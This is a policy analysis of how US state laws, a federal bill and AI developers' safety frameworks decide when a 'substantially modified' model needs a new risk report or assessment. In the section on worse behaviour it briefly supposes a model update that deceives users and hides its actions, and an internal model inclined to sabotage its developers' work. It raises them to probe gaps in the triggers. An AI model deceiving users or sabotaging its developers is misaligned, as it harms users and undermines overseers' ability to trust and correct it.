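The first sentence gives the office a decent argument that it may define "substantially modified". Nobody can apply the reporting duty without deciding which models the phrase covers, and agencies commonly define undefined terms in the laws they administer. Smaller frontier developers would benefit most from a definition, because they must produce the basic report and the Act gives them no test to follow. But the legislature told each large developer to explain how it decides for itself whether a model has been substantially modified. A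 single official definition would leave that clause with little purpose, and a developer could argue that the office had overturned the legislature's choice.

A minimum standard would be easier to defend. The office could say that a model is substantially modified whenever it crosses one of the developer's own capability thresholds, and leave other cases to the developer's test. It could also specify what "in detail" requires, such as naming the earlier version used for comparison.

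The second sentence might support a more useful rule. The office could require a short notice of every update that a developer judged *not* to be substantial, with the reason. At present, a developer that decides an update is minor publishes nothing under the Act, so outsiders may not know that it made a decision they could question. A notice would fit "additional reporting" quite well, but the power to "consider" a requirement might not include the power to impose it. Morrison Foerster read the wording as including both.

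The office's authority to order new tests is much more doubtful. As in California, the transparency report summarises the developer's assessments under its own framework. A rule could require a clearer summary or a statement of which version the developer tested, but requiring the developer to repeat the tests would go well beyond reporting.

As of early December 2026, the office does not appear to have proposed a rule or issued guidance on modified models. Its public steps have dealt with staffing and registration. WRFA reported that Hochul planned in the coming months to explore ways to build on the Act. From January 2028, the office must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the law.

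### Registration and internal models

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that registration opened on November 10. From January 1, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or if the information in the statement materially changes. The Act requires the statement to list the developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and a model update changes none of these.

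But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". If the office asked for a list of frontier models and the computing used to train each one, a material change to that list would require a new filing. The office would then know which models exceed 10^26 operations, which outsiders now have to guess. Such a request may stretch a clause about company details, but the text allows it.

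For models in internal use, a large developer needs the office's approval to replace the default three-month schedule for its risk summaries. California's agency has no such veto. The office could therefore refuse a yearly schedule, or accept one on condition that the developer also reports after each major internal upgrade. It could not use this clause to require summaries more often than every three months, because the developer can always keep the default.

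### Penalties and finding violations

The office can impose a $1,000 daily penalty for a missing or false disclosure statement. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a missing transparency report or a breach of the developer's own framework.

New York's higher limit for repeat violations could matter because developers update their models often. Suppose a company releases five substantially modified models without reports, and each omission counts as a violation. The maximum penalty would be $5 million in California. In New York it would be $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other four, or $13 million in total. Under the December 2025 text, which set those limits at $10 million and $30 million, the total would have been $130 million. The amended Act does not say whether a violation counts as "subsequent" just because it happened later or only after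 a court has ruled on the first.

Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17, with Cristy Phillips as its incoming leader. EconoTimes reported that the unit was still hiring. The unit may have trouble finding cases about modified models, because the amendment removed the original Act's protection for employees and contractors who report safety concerns. The public can send reports to DIGIT, but the Act provides this channel for critical safety incidents, which do not include a missing transparency report.

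### What an Illinois auditor could check

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same trigger as the other two laws. It does not define "substantial" either, according to Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The act requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make reports on successive versions easier to compare.

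The Illinois Act does not require large developers to publish a framework until January 1, 2028. Its clause on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies when the Act takes effect at the start of 2027. For a year, Illinois would therefore require reports on substantially modified models without requiring developers to publish a test for which models qualify. Large developers will already have tests for California and New York, but an Illinois lawsuit in 2027 would probably have to rely on the meaning of "substantially modified."

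From 2028, a large developer must also hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance with section 10 of the Act. That section includes the duties to report on modified models and to comply with the framework, so the audit covers a developer's decision that an update was minor. New York's original Act and an earlier draft of California's also required an annual audit, but both states dropped the requirement.

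The Act leaves the method to the auditor. A sensible auditor might list every change to a frontier model during the year and set aside those with a transparency report. For each remaining change, the auditor could ask for the training records, test scores and launch approval, and apply the developer's published test to them. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it published, so the auditor could see any threshold redacted from the public version. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, which should show who made these decisions and whether anyone could challenge them.

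An annual audit is well suited to detecting gradual change because the auditor sees a year's updates together. In the earlier example, a developer makes five 4-point updates under a framework with a 10-point trigger. If the framework measures change from the last assessed version, the auditor can see that the third update brought the total to 12 points and needed a report. If it measures from the previous version, no update reaches 10 points, and the developer has complied with its test all year. Under the Act, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and does not have to judge whether the test was a good one.

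Missing records may be a bigger problem. The Act does not require a developer to write down why it judged an update minor. If the team decided this in a short meeting, an auditor may find nothing to examine a year later and could only criticise the lack of controls. The Act also does not clearly let auditors test a model themselves, since "materials" more naturally means documents. If the developer never measured the ability that changed, the auditor might not notice the change.

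The auditor cannot order the developer to publish a report. The auditor must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations, and so must also judge what is material. Within 30 days of receiving the audit, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, who can then sue. The audit gives the Attorney General much better evidence than California's can expect without a tip from an insider. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids financial ties and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has some reason to be lenient.

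### Congress may take over the trigger

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override all three state triggers while keeping their wording. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), frontier developers would have to publish a transparency report when they deploy a "new or substantially modified frontier model". The bill also provides for annual compliance audits. Under its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a licensed outside body would assess whether a "very large" developer's framework is adequate. That body could presumably object that a developer's test for modified models is too lenient, which goes further than checking whether the developer followed the test.

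The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* says the bill's pre-emption clause, which would override state law, covers transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It also says the sponsor's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the bill passed, New York's office would probably lose any power to define the phrase. The post also warns that nothing in the bill ties pre-emption to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency requirements but left pre-emption in place, developers could have no legal duty in the United States to report on a modified model.

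Illinois could let a federal law replace its own trigger even without pre-emption. A developer that follows a federal law designated by the state agency counts as complying with the Illinois Act, to the extent that it meets the federal requirements. New York has a similar provision, but only for incident reports. The Illinois conditions for designation do not mention reports on modified models, but one requires the federal law to address catastrophic risk in ways "substantially equivalent" to the Illinois Act, so the agency could insist on a comparable trigger.

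Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, so the state laws still stand, and large developers still write the tests that determine when a report is due.

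## Anthropic: from a numerical trigger to a judgment about capability

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has set rules for when to reassess its Claude models since September 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. Until February 2026, the company had to test a model thoroughly again after a fourfold rise in a measure called effective compute or after a fixed period of further training. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it judges a new public model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It wrote a different document to comply with SB 53, and that document must contain its own test for modified models.

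### Four times the effective compute, or six months

The first version of the policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. GovAI, an AI governance research group, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. That promise depended on regular testing, because a company that tests too rarely may release a model before learning that it has reached the next level.

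Version 1.0 set a three-month interval between assessments. From October 2024, version 2.0 required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic's changelog lists a change to the interval but not to the compute threshold, which suggests that the fourfold figure dates from version 1.0. Version 2.2, the last before the 2026 rewrite, kept both numbers.

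Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first ran a preliminary assessment to see whether a new or existing model was "notably more capable" than the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model that met either numerical condition had to undergo a comprehensive assessment itself, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could not cancel it. If the model met neither condition, the policy required no further testing, but the officer could still order a comprehensive assessment.

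A comprehensive assessment took far more work. Staff had to identify the most likely routes to catastrophe and run tests that could give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try hard to bring out those skills, including in versions of the model without safety training, and forecast how results might change before the next round. Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and decide what to do within about a month of the trigger.

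### How effective compute works

A new model has K times the effective compute of a baseline model if it performs as well as the baseline would have with K times as much computing power for training. Effective compute therefore rises with better training methods as well as larger training runs.

Suppose that a test score in some dangerous field rises by 3 points whenever a developer doubles the training compute and changes nothing else. The last fully assessed model scored 60. A new model uses only 1.5 times as much computing, but its developer has improved the training method, and it scores 67. Its gain of 7 points is worth 7/3 doublings:

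K = 2^(7/3) ≈ 5.0

The increase is more than fourfold, so a comprehensive assessment is due even though raw computing power rose by only half. Better methods account for the remaining factor of about 3.4. On this invented scale, the fourfold trigger equals two doublings, or 6 points.

The rule also applied to cumulative change. If each update multiplied effective compute by 1.5, the total would reach about 3.4 times the baseline after three updates and 5.1 times after four, so the fourth would trigger an assessment. Preliminary assessments did not change the baseline, because Anthropic compared each model with the last one to undergo a *comprehensive* assessment.

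However, Anthropic defined the measure for pretrained models and planned to track it during pre-training, so it would have missed most of what a developer does to a model afterwards. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no metric for fine-tuning, better prompting or agent scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps), and used the six-month limit instead. That limit is a crude substitute because it is the same whether a developer spends six months on minor adjustments or on intensive reinforcement learning.

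The number also involved more judgment than it appeared to. Anthropic planned to combine results from several datasets, such as coding and science, and would have chosen how much weight to give each. It called effective compute an open research question and reserved the right to replace that measure.

### An assessment that ran three days late

When Anthropic introduced version 2.0 of its policy, it published the cases in which it had fallen short during the first year, and it still lists them on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). In one case, it had completed its then most recent evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said the delay let its teams get better performance out of the model, which made the results more reliable.

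Anthropic responded by clarifying how to measure the interval and extending it from three months to six. According to the changelog, the three-month schedule had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. This is a reasonable complaint, since a rushed test that underestimates a model's capabilities can be worse than a late one. But cutting the minimum number of rounds from about four a year to two went well beyond what a three-day overrun required.

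Anthropic also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and taking the best, or asking it to reason step by step. This probably mattered more for safety, because a model tested without these techniques can look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic considered the risk of serious underestimation low and began tracking such gaps.

Still, the three-day overrun shows why a numerical limit is useful. Anyone with the dates could identify the breach, and Anthropic disclosed it. There would have been no breach to disclose if the policy had called for testing "when appropriate".

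### Version 3.4: a regular report and two extra triggers

Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest version as of early December.

Its main safeguard is that Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of what it has released. The report covers all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal models that Anthropic determines could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. For each model, Anthropic describes its tests of capability and behaviour, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It may analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

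The report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. A model released the day after that date could therefore go about seven months before a Risk Report covers it, because Anthropic could take up to 30 days to publish the report that omits it and another six months to publish the next one.

Two further triggers apply between reports:

- Anthropic must publish an analysis of a model's risks when it publicly deploys one that it determines is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already publicly analysed.
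- It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks that significantly exceed those of all such models. The risks that count are dangerous misbehaviour by the model itself and the automation of research.

The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that an internal model's risks are significantly greater, and the policy sets no deadline for making that determination. Staff could debate the question for two months before the 30 days begin.

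| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-based trigger | Six months of post-training improvements | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Risk Report every 3–6 months |
| Capability trigger for a public model | Fourfold effective compute | "Significantly more capable" | "Significantly more capable" |
| Compared with | Last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment | Models in the latest Risk Report | All models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
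| Duty | Test again | Publish a discussion | Publish an analysis |

Under version 2.2, a large enough change obliged Anthropic to run new tests (last row). Under version 3.4, it obliges Anthropic to publish an analysis, which need not be supported by new tests. This leaves Anthropic more room to reuse old results, although in practice it tests its models before release and promises to put "significant effort" into investigating risks for its Risk Reports.

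### What version 3.3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company to discuss a new public model if it was significantly more capable than any model in the most recent Risk Report. Under version 3.4, the comparison is with every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including those covered only in a system card. Anthropic presumably made this change in version 3.3, in May, because that version's changelog entry mentions a refined approach to "off-cycle updates" and the entries for the other amendments mention no change to this trigger.

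The new baseline makes the trigger harder to meet when updates are frequent. Suppose Anthropic treats a rise of 5 points on a capability index as significant. The latest Risk Report covers a model that scored 150, and the next three releases score 153, 156 and 159. Each release has a system card that analyses its risks. Under version 3.0, the second and third releases are 6 and 9 points above the baseline, so both need a discussion. Under version 3.4, each release is only 3 points above the last analysed model, so none of them meets the trigger.

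The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because the baseline moves only when Anthropic has publicly analysed a model, which is roughly what the duty requires. If Anthropic released the first two models without analysis, the baseline would stay at 150 and the third model would clearly meet the trigger. The change also means Anthropic doesn't have to repeat what it has just published about a model in a system card.

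Version 2.2 reset the count only after a comprehensive assessment with four specified parts. The weak point of version 3.4 is that it does not state how thorough a public analysis must be to move the baseline, so a few paragraphs in a system card might be enough. The clause also joins three kinds of risk (chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misbehaviour, and automated research) with "or", so on a literal reading a model could become part of the baseline after Anthropic had analysed only one of them.

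Anthropic has also changed the trigger for internal models. Version 3.0 compared an internal model's risks with those of Anthropic's public models, across all the risks in the policy, including chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 leaves weapons out of this trigger. That is defensible because the public cannot ask an internal model for help with a weapon, although a thief who stole the model's weights could.

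Part of this change came before version 3.3. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks, commitment by commitment. It found that version 3.1 changed which models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover it. Anthropic showed the edit in its redline, a marked-up copy of the text, but did not mention it in either of its written summaries.

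### Worse behaviour and gradual change

A public update could score the same as its predecessor on every capability test but deceive users more often and hide what it is doing. The trigger for public models would not apply, because the update is no more capable. Anthropic would discuss the model's propensities in an off-cycle analysis, but only a gain in capability requires that analysis.

The internal trigger is broader because it depends on risk. An internal model that became more inclined to sabotage its developers' work could pose significantly greater risks without any gain in ability. Anthropic's staff presumably use its public models too, so the deceptive update arguably also counts as an "internally deployed model" under this trigger. But the policy treats public and internal deployment as separate categories and doesn't settle the point.

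The old numerical thresholds were no better at catching the deceptive update, because effective compute measures performance and the comprehensive assessment looked for dangerous capabilities. The Risk Report is an improvement in this respect, because Anthropic must include tests of behaviour for each model it covers. A Risk Report would eventually cover the deceptive update, but updates arrive about every ten weeks, so Anthropic might have replaced it by then.

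Weakening an existing model's safeguards, for example by loosening its filters, raises a similar problem because the model's capability does not change. Anthropic promises either to keep its practices in line with its latest Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". Readers could therefore learn of looser filters months after Anthropic introduced them. Anthropic also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk.

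An improvement in hacking alone is harder to classify. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the list, and version 3.4 has no capability threshold for hacking. A model that became much better only at hacking might still count as "significantly more capable", since the phrase is not limited to any field. But Anthropic could also reasonably read the phrase to mean overall ability.

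Whether Anthropic's policy catches gradual change depends on whether Anthropic analyses the risks of each update. The policy catches a series of small updates that Anthropic releases without this analysis, because the baseline stays where it was. If Anthropic briefly analyses each update, the policy catches the series only through the next Risk Report, and even there Anthropic does not have to compare the model with any fixed earlier one.

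Shortly before the rewrite, Anthropic made a commitment that would have handled this better. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model "clearly exceeding Opus 4.5's capabilities". "Clearly" is also a judgment, but the baseline is fixed. Once the models had clearly passed Opus 4.5, each new frontier model would need a report, however little it improved on the previous one.

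### Who decides and who checks

The policy does not specify who at Anthropic determines whether a model is significantly more capable. The decision probably falls to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Anthropic does not have to publish a decision that a model falls short of the trigger, or record the reasons.

The procedure for Risk Reports is more detailed. Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect comments from inside the company and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to choose some of its directors and protect its public mission.

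The executives normally make the decision and then share it with the board and the trust. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only when it relies heavily on the argument that its models pose little marginal risk because other companies' models are already dangerous. An ordinary claim that a new model is much like the last one would not need their approval.

The trust has gained some power since February. Under version 3.2, it can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval of the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a report with almost no redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days on its reasoning, evidence and what it withheld. The reviewers cannot block a release, though their comments could embarrass the company.

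Without such a request, an outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The policy provides for outside review of Risk Reports, but not of off-cycle analyses or of decisions that no such analysis is due.

About once a year, Anthropic must also commission an outside organisation to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could easily tell whether a Risk Report was late. Checking the capability trigger would be much harder, because the review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Under version 2.2, a reviewer could have compared the effective-compute figure with the threshold of 4. The current trigger has no such figure, though the reviewer can still ask whether someone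 made a determination.

Employees may be better placed to object, because Anthropic must give complete Risk Reports to at least 200 of them and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among those who receive it. An engineer who thinks a release was significantly more capable than its predecessors could use this channel, but would have to persuade the company that its judgment was wrong.

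### A separate framework for SB 53

Anthropic describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy, and wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations. The compliance framework, rather than the commitments above, is its official response to California's requirement that large developers publish a test for modified models. It covers hacking, weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and sorts models into risk tiers.

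Anthropic's announcement of the framework does not explain how the company determines that a model is "substantially modified", and the phrase does not appear in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance framework itself is therefore the only place to look for the wording that binds Anthropic. The company's legal test may be the same as "significantly more capable", but this cannot be assumed, because a substantial modification could also include changes in behaviour or safeguards that leave capability unchanged.

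Anthropic has revised the compliance framework three times since December 2025, most recently on July 24. The changelog, which Zhu reproduces, mentions new risk tiers and thresholds but no change to the test for modified models. This is only weak evidence that the test has stayed the same, because outsiders could not compare the texts. Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the site that hosted them by the time Zhu collected the documents.

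SB 53's penalty for breaking a published framework applies to Anthropic's compliance framework, not to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic could therefore miss the deadline for a Risk Report without necessarily breaking SB 53.

A change to one document can still lead to a change in the other. Anthropic changed its threshold for automated research in the voluntary policy on July 8, and aligned the compliance framework with it 16 days later. The company had favoured a duty to report on modified models before California adopted one. Its proposal for legislation, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, would have required developers to update a system card if they "substantially revised" the model. When Anthropic repeated the idea in its December announcement, it used SB 53's phrase, which neither Anthropic nor the legislature defined.

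### The debate over numbers and judgment

Anthropic does not seem to have given a specific reason for dropping the fourfold trigger. Zhu found that Anthropic described the new schedule of Risk Reports in its post introducing version 3.0 but never stated that it had removed the trigger. It used the post mainly to explain why it no longer promised to meet certain safety standards regardless of what its competitors did. That argument concerns pauses and safeguards, so it does not explain why the company should stop measuring how much a model has improved.

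Anthropic's earlier statements suggest why it made this change. In 2024, it replaced several fixed testing rules because predefined tests might miss new dangers and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. By February 2026, it was struggling to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research, and the assessments had become more subjective than it wanted. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a risk threshold.

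Changes in how developers train models strengthen the case against the old trigger. A measure that Anthropic tracks during pre-training, like pretraining loss, doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which now accounts for much of what a new release can do. A fourfold rule might not have triggered a reassessment during a year of large improvements, in which case only the time-based trigger would have required one.

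Anthropic admitted that its numerical threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". In version 3.0, it set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. Readers could not tell whether that meant faster progress in AI or more productive researchers, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant faster progress. It revised the threshold again in version 3.4 to cover cases where AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

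But a reassessment trigger needs much less precision than a threshold for halting a release. If the halting threshold is wrong, a company may lose a lot of money or deploy something dangerous, whereas a reassessment trigger set slightly too low only leads to some unnecessary tests. Anthropic learned from its three-month schedule that those tests are expensive, but it could have raised the multiple or changed what it measured and still kept a numerical trigger.

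Critics also object that outsiders cannot hold a company to a judgment. Mowshowitz's complaint about the unclear biology threshold applies here too. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, noting that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. But it could point out that outsiders were never able to calculate effective compute, since they had neither its datasets nor its weighting. The number would mainly have helped auditors, employees and the board, who could have asked to see it.

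Zhu's main objection is to how Anthropic and other developers announce such changes. Of the 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0, Anthropic clearly identified 28, referred vaguely to 31, including the removal of the fourfold trigger, and did not mention 27. Most of the changed commitments became weaker. Anthropic publishes redlines for its smaller amendments but did not publish one for this rewrite, its largest. Zhu wants developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

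These counts depend on some difficult classifications. The fourfold trigger, for example, was first classified as a commitment that Anthropic had silently removed. Zhu later reclassified it as weakened and partly announced, because the Risk Report schedule had replaced it. Claude models did much of the coding, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. Zhu also warns against reading an omission as an attempt to hide something.

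Anthropic's best defence of the new system is that a thorough report every few months may reveal more than frequent, rushed assessments. Anthropic aims to hold Risk Reports to a higher standard than system cards, and the reports cover behaviour and safeguards, which effective compute did not measure. This defence supports the reports, but it does not show that the trigger between reports has to rest on judgment alone.

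Version 2.2 had already combined the two approaches. A numerical trigger set the minimum for reassessment, and an officer could order more. Anthropic could do so again by promising an off-cycle analysis whenever a public model's score on its capability index exceeds the scores of all models in the latest Risk Report by a stated amount. That amount would have to be fairly large, because the margin of error for Mythos 5.1 alone spanned about 11 points. The officer could still order an analysis for a smaller gain, or for a model whose only change was worse behavior.

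## OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other large developers: what counts as a significant change

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon have all published frameworks that cover what they do when a model changes. Only Microsoft puts a number on how much extra training counts as significant. The others rely on words such as "material", "major" and "substantial", much as Anthropic now does. California requires large developers to explain when they consider a model "substantially modified". Google DeepMind comes closest to setting a test, while Meta uses the phrase without defining it and OpenAI and xAI do not use it.

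### OpenAI: a voluntary framework and a legal one

The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is OpenAI's voluntary system for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. Version 2, from April 2025, appears to be the latest. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as focusing more sharply on specific risks, strengthening the requirements for reducing them, and clarifying the guidance on testing and disclosure. OpenAI still applied the framework in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released.

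OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the risks of that threshold in a report on its safeguards. This includes every frontier model the company plans to release. It can also include a change in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. The company's leadership makes the final decision on deployment after advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group.

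OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official response to SB 53 and summarises its safety rules for the EU. OpenAI (2026) announced it on May 28 and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The new framework covers both frontier models under California law and the EU's "general-purpose models with systemic risk", so the EU rules can bring in a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

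Before OpenAI deploys a covered model, it tests whether the model reaches performance levels that OpenAI set in advance as signs of danger. Low scores can help rule out a dangerous capability, but high scores don't prove the model has it, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and expensive outside evaluations, before making an overall judgment. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out.

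OpenAI has three further procedures for keeping an assessment up to date:

- It may run "lighter-touch" tests when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The results help it decide whether to add safeguards or update its report on the model.
- It will complete a full risk assessment and update the report "as appropriate" if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are a material change in capabilities from further post-training, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident.
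- Every six months, it will decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models.

An update therefore moves from lighter tests to a full assessment when there is evidence that OpenAI's earlier argument for accepting the risk no longer holds. This criterion is sensible because it covers new tools and incidents as well as new training. But the lighter tests are optional, and if OpenAI skips them, it may never find the evidence that would require a full assessment.

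OpenAI does not consider a six-month update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last one. METR's template has a similar exception, but it also requires the model's affordances to have stayed the same. OpenAI could therefore give a model many more users and less oversight and still skip the six-month update, although the second procedure would apply if those changes materially undermined OpenAI's case for accepting the risk.

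OpenAI promises to document the foreseeable conditions under which that case would no longer hold. The list would in effect be a set of reassessment triggers for one model, and would be more useful than a general promise to watch for material changes. OpenAI does not commit to publishing it.

OpenAI has largely left open what counts as a substantial modification under California's SB 53. It treats its EU Model Reports as the transparency reports that SB 53 requires, but it limits the "materially undermined" procedure to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI could argue that this procedure describes its approach to substantial modifications. California's Attorney General could reply that a rule for updating European reports does not explain when the state's separate duty applies. OpenAI's position will be weaker in New York from January, because developers there must describe their test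 "in detail".

The legal framework also doesn't specify who decides whether a change is material. OpenAI lists the people who can propose changes to the framework itself, including the Head of Preparedness and the General Counsel, and gives the board of its Irish subsidiary oversight of risk for EU purposes.

### Google DeepMind: two conditions for a full assessment

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* appears to be 3.1, published on April 17, 2026. It was still the newest version listed on the company's website in late July. Google does not seem to have published a separate framework for SB 53.

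Google DeepMind's framework uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In 2026, the company added lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe risks. A "critical capability assessment" is its full test of how close a model is to either kind of level.

Every new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google DeepMind decides whether there has been a "substantial modification" that requires another full assessment. (The EU AI Act gives this term a different, legal meaning.) A later version must meet both of these conditions:

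1. It has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google DeepMind believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for accepting the model's risks.

The effect of the second condition depends on whether the earlier version had reached any capability level. If it had not, Google DeepMind accepted its risks for that reason alone, so what matters is whether the new version might have reached one. If it had, Google DeepMind relied on safeguards to justify accepting the risks, and a more capable version might be able to defeat those safeguards or do more harm when they fail.

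A new version needs a full assessment only if it meets both conditions, so a model that improves only at writing poetry does not need one, which avoids pointless work. But neither does a model that deceives its users more often without becoming more capable, even if its behaviour undermines the justification. Google DeepMind partly covers this case elsewhere. Once a model is capable enough at stealth and at understanding its own situation, the company periodically assesses its misalignment risk, though it does not state how often, and may consider how the model tends to behave.

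In practice, staff check for a material change when a post-training run ends. They consider the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the company's dangerous-capability tests to confirm the model is still below the relevant levels. If the change meets both conditions, the full assessment follows.

Google DeepMind treats versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same "foundational training run". A release built on a new pre-training run is therefore a new model and automatically gets a full assessment. A release built on an earlier run gets one only if it meets the two conditions, even if it has a new name and reinforcement learning has greatly improved it.

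The strongest part of the test is that Google DeepMind compares each version with the last one that went through a *full* assessment. A light check does not change that baseline, so small gains add up until they are large enough to meet the first condition.

Another part of the framework is less strict about gradual change. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below its critical levels, to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If a model hits an alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the critical level, the response may include changing the threshold. That makes sense if the test was badly chosen, but raising the threshold several times in a row would delay the warning each time.

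### What Google DeepMind gave up since 2024

In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists that version as defunct in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Version 3.1 of the framework contains neither number.

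Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by 1.5 and updates arrive every ten weeks. The computing trigger would apply at the fifth update, when effective compute reached about 7.6 times its starting level. The time trigger would apply at the second update, after 20 weeks. Under version 3.1, a full assessment might be due at the first update or at none of the five, depending on what Google DeepMind concluded about each.

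Under the new rule, a check after each post-training run could come more often than every three months, and the company can respond to a dangerous improvement that used little computing power. But the 2024 version at least aimed to limit the time between evaluations. Now the company can keep updating a model for a year without a full assessment, as long as it finds each time that the two conditions are not met.

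Google DeepMind also does not make clear who reaches that finding. It refers to "the appropriate governance function" and to legal, compliance and safety reviews, but names no committee or post. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review published on Substack, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls the new governance section "thin" and criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

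### Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Amazon

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, updated in April 2026, covers "new or substantially modified" models but doesn't define the phrase. It does list changes that call for a new "preparedness report". These include a substantial increase in total compute, crossing a risk threshold, and significant changes that materially increase capabilities in a dangerous field.

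Meta's computing trigger accounts for gradual change because it compares the new version's total computing with that of the last version that had a published report. If that earlier total was 20 units and each update adds 2, the increase reaches 50% with the fifth update. However, Meta does not state how large an increase is "substantial", and it promises reports only "as appropriate".

Meta has no such starting point for capabilities. It presumes that a "non-material" modification leaves a model at the same risk threshold, even if the change increases capabilities in a dangerous field. A model could therefore keep its original rating through a series of improvements, each too small to count as material, until someone notices that it has crossed a threshold. The presumption also puts the burden of proof on anyone who believes an update is riskier than it looks.

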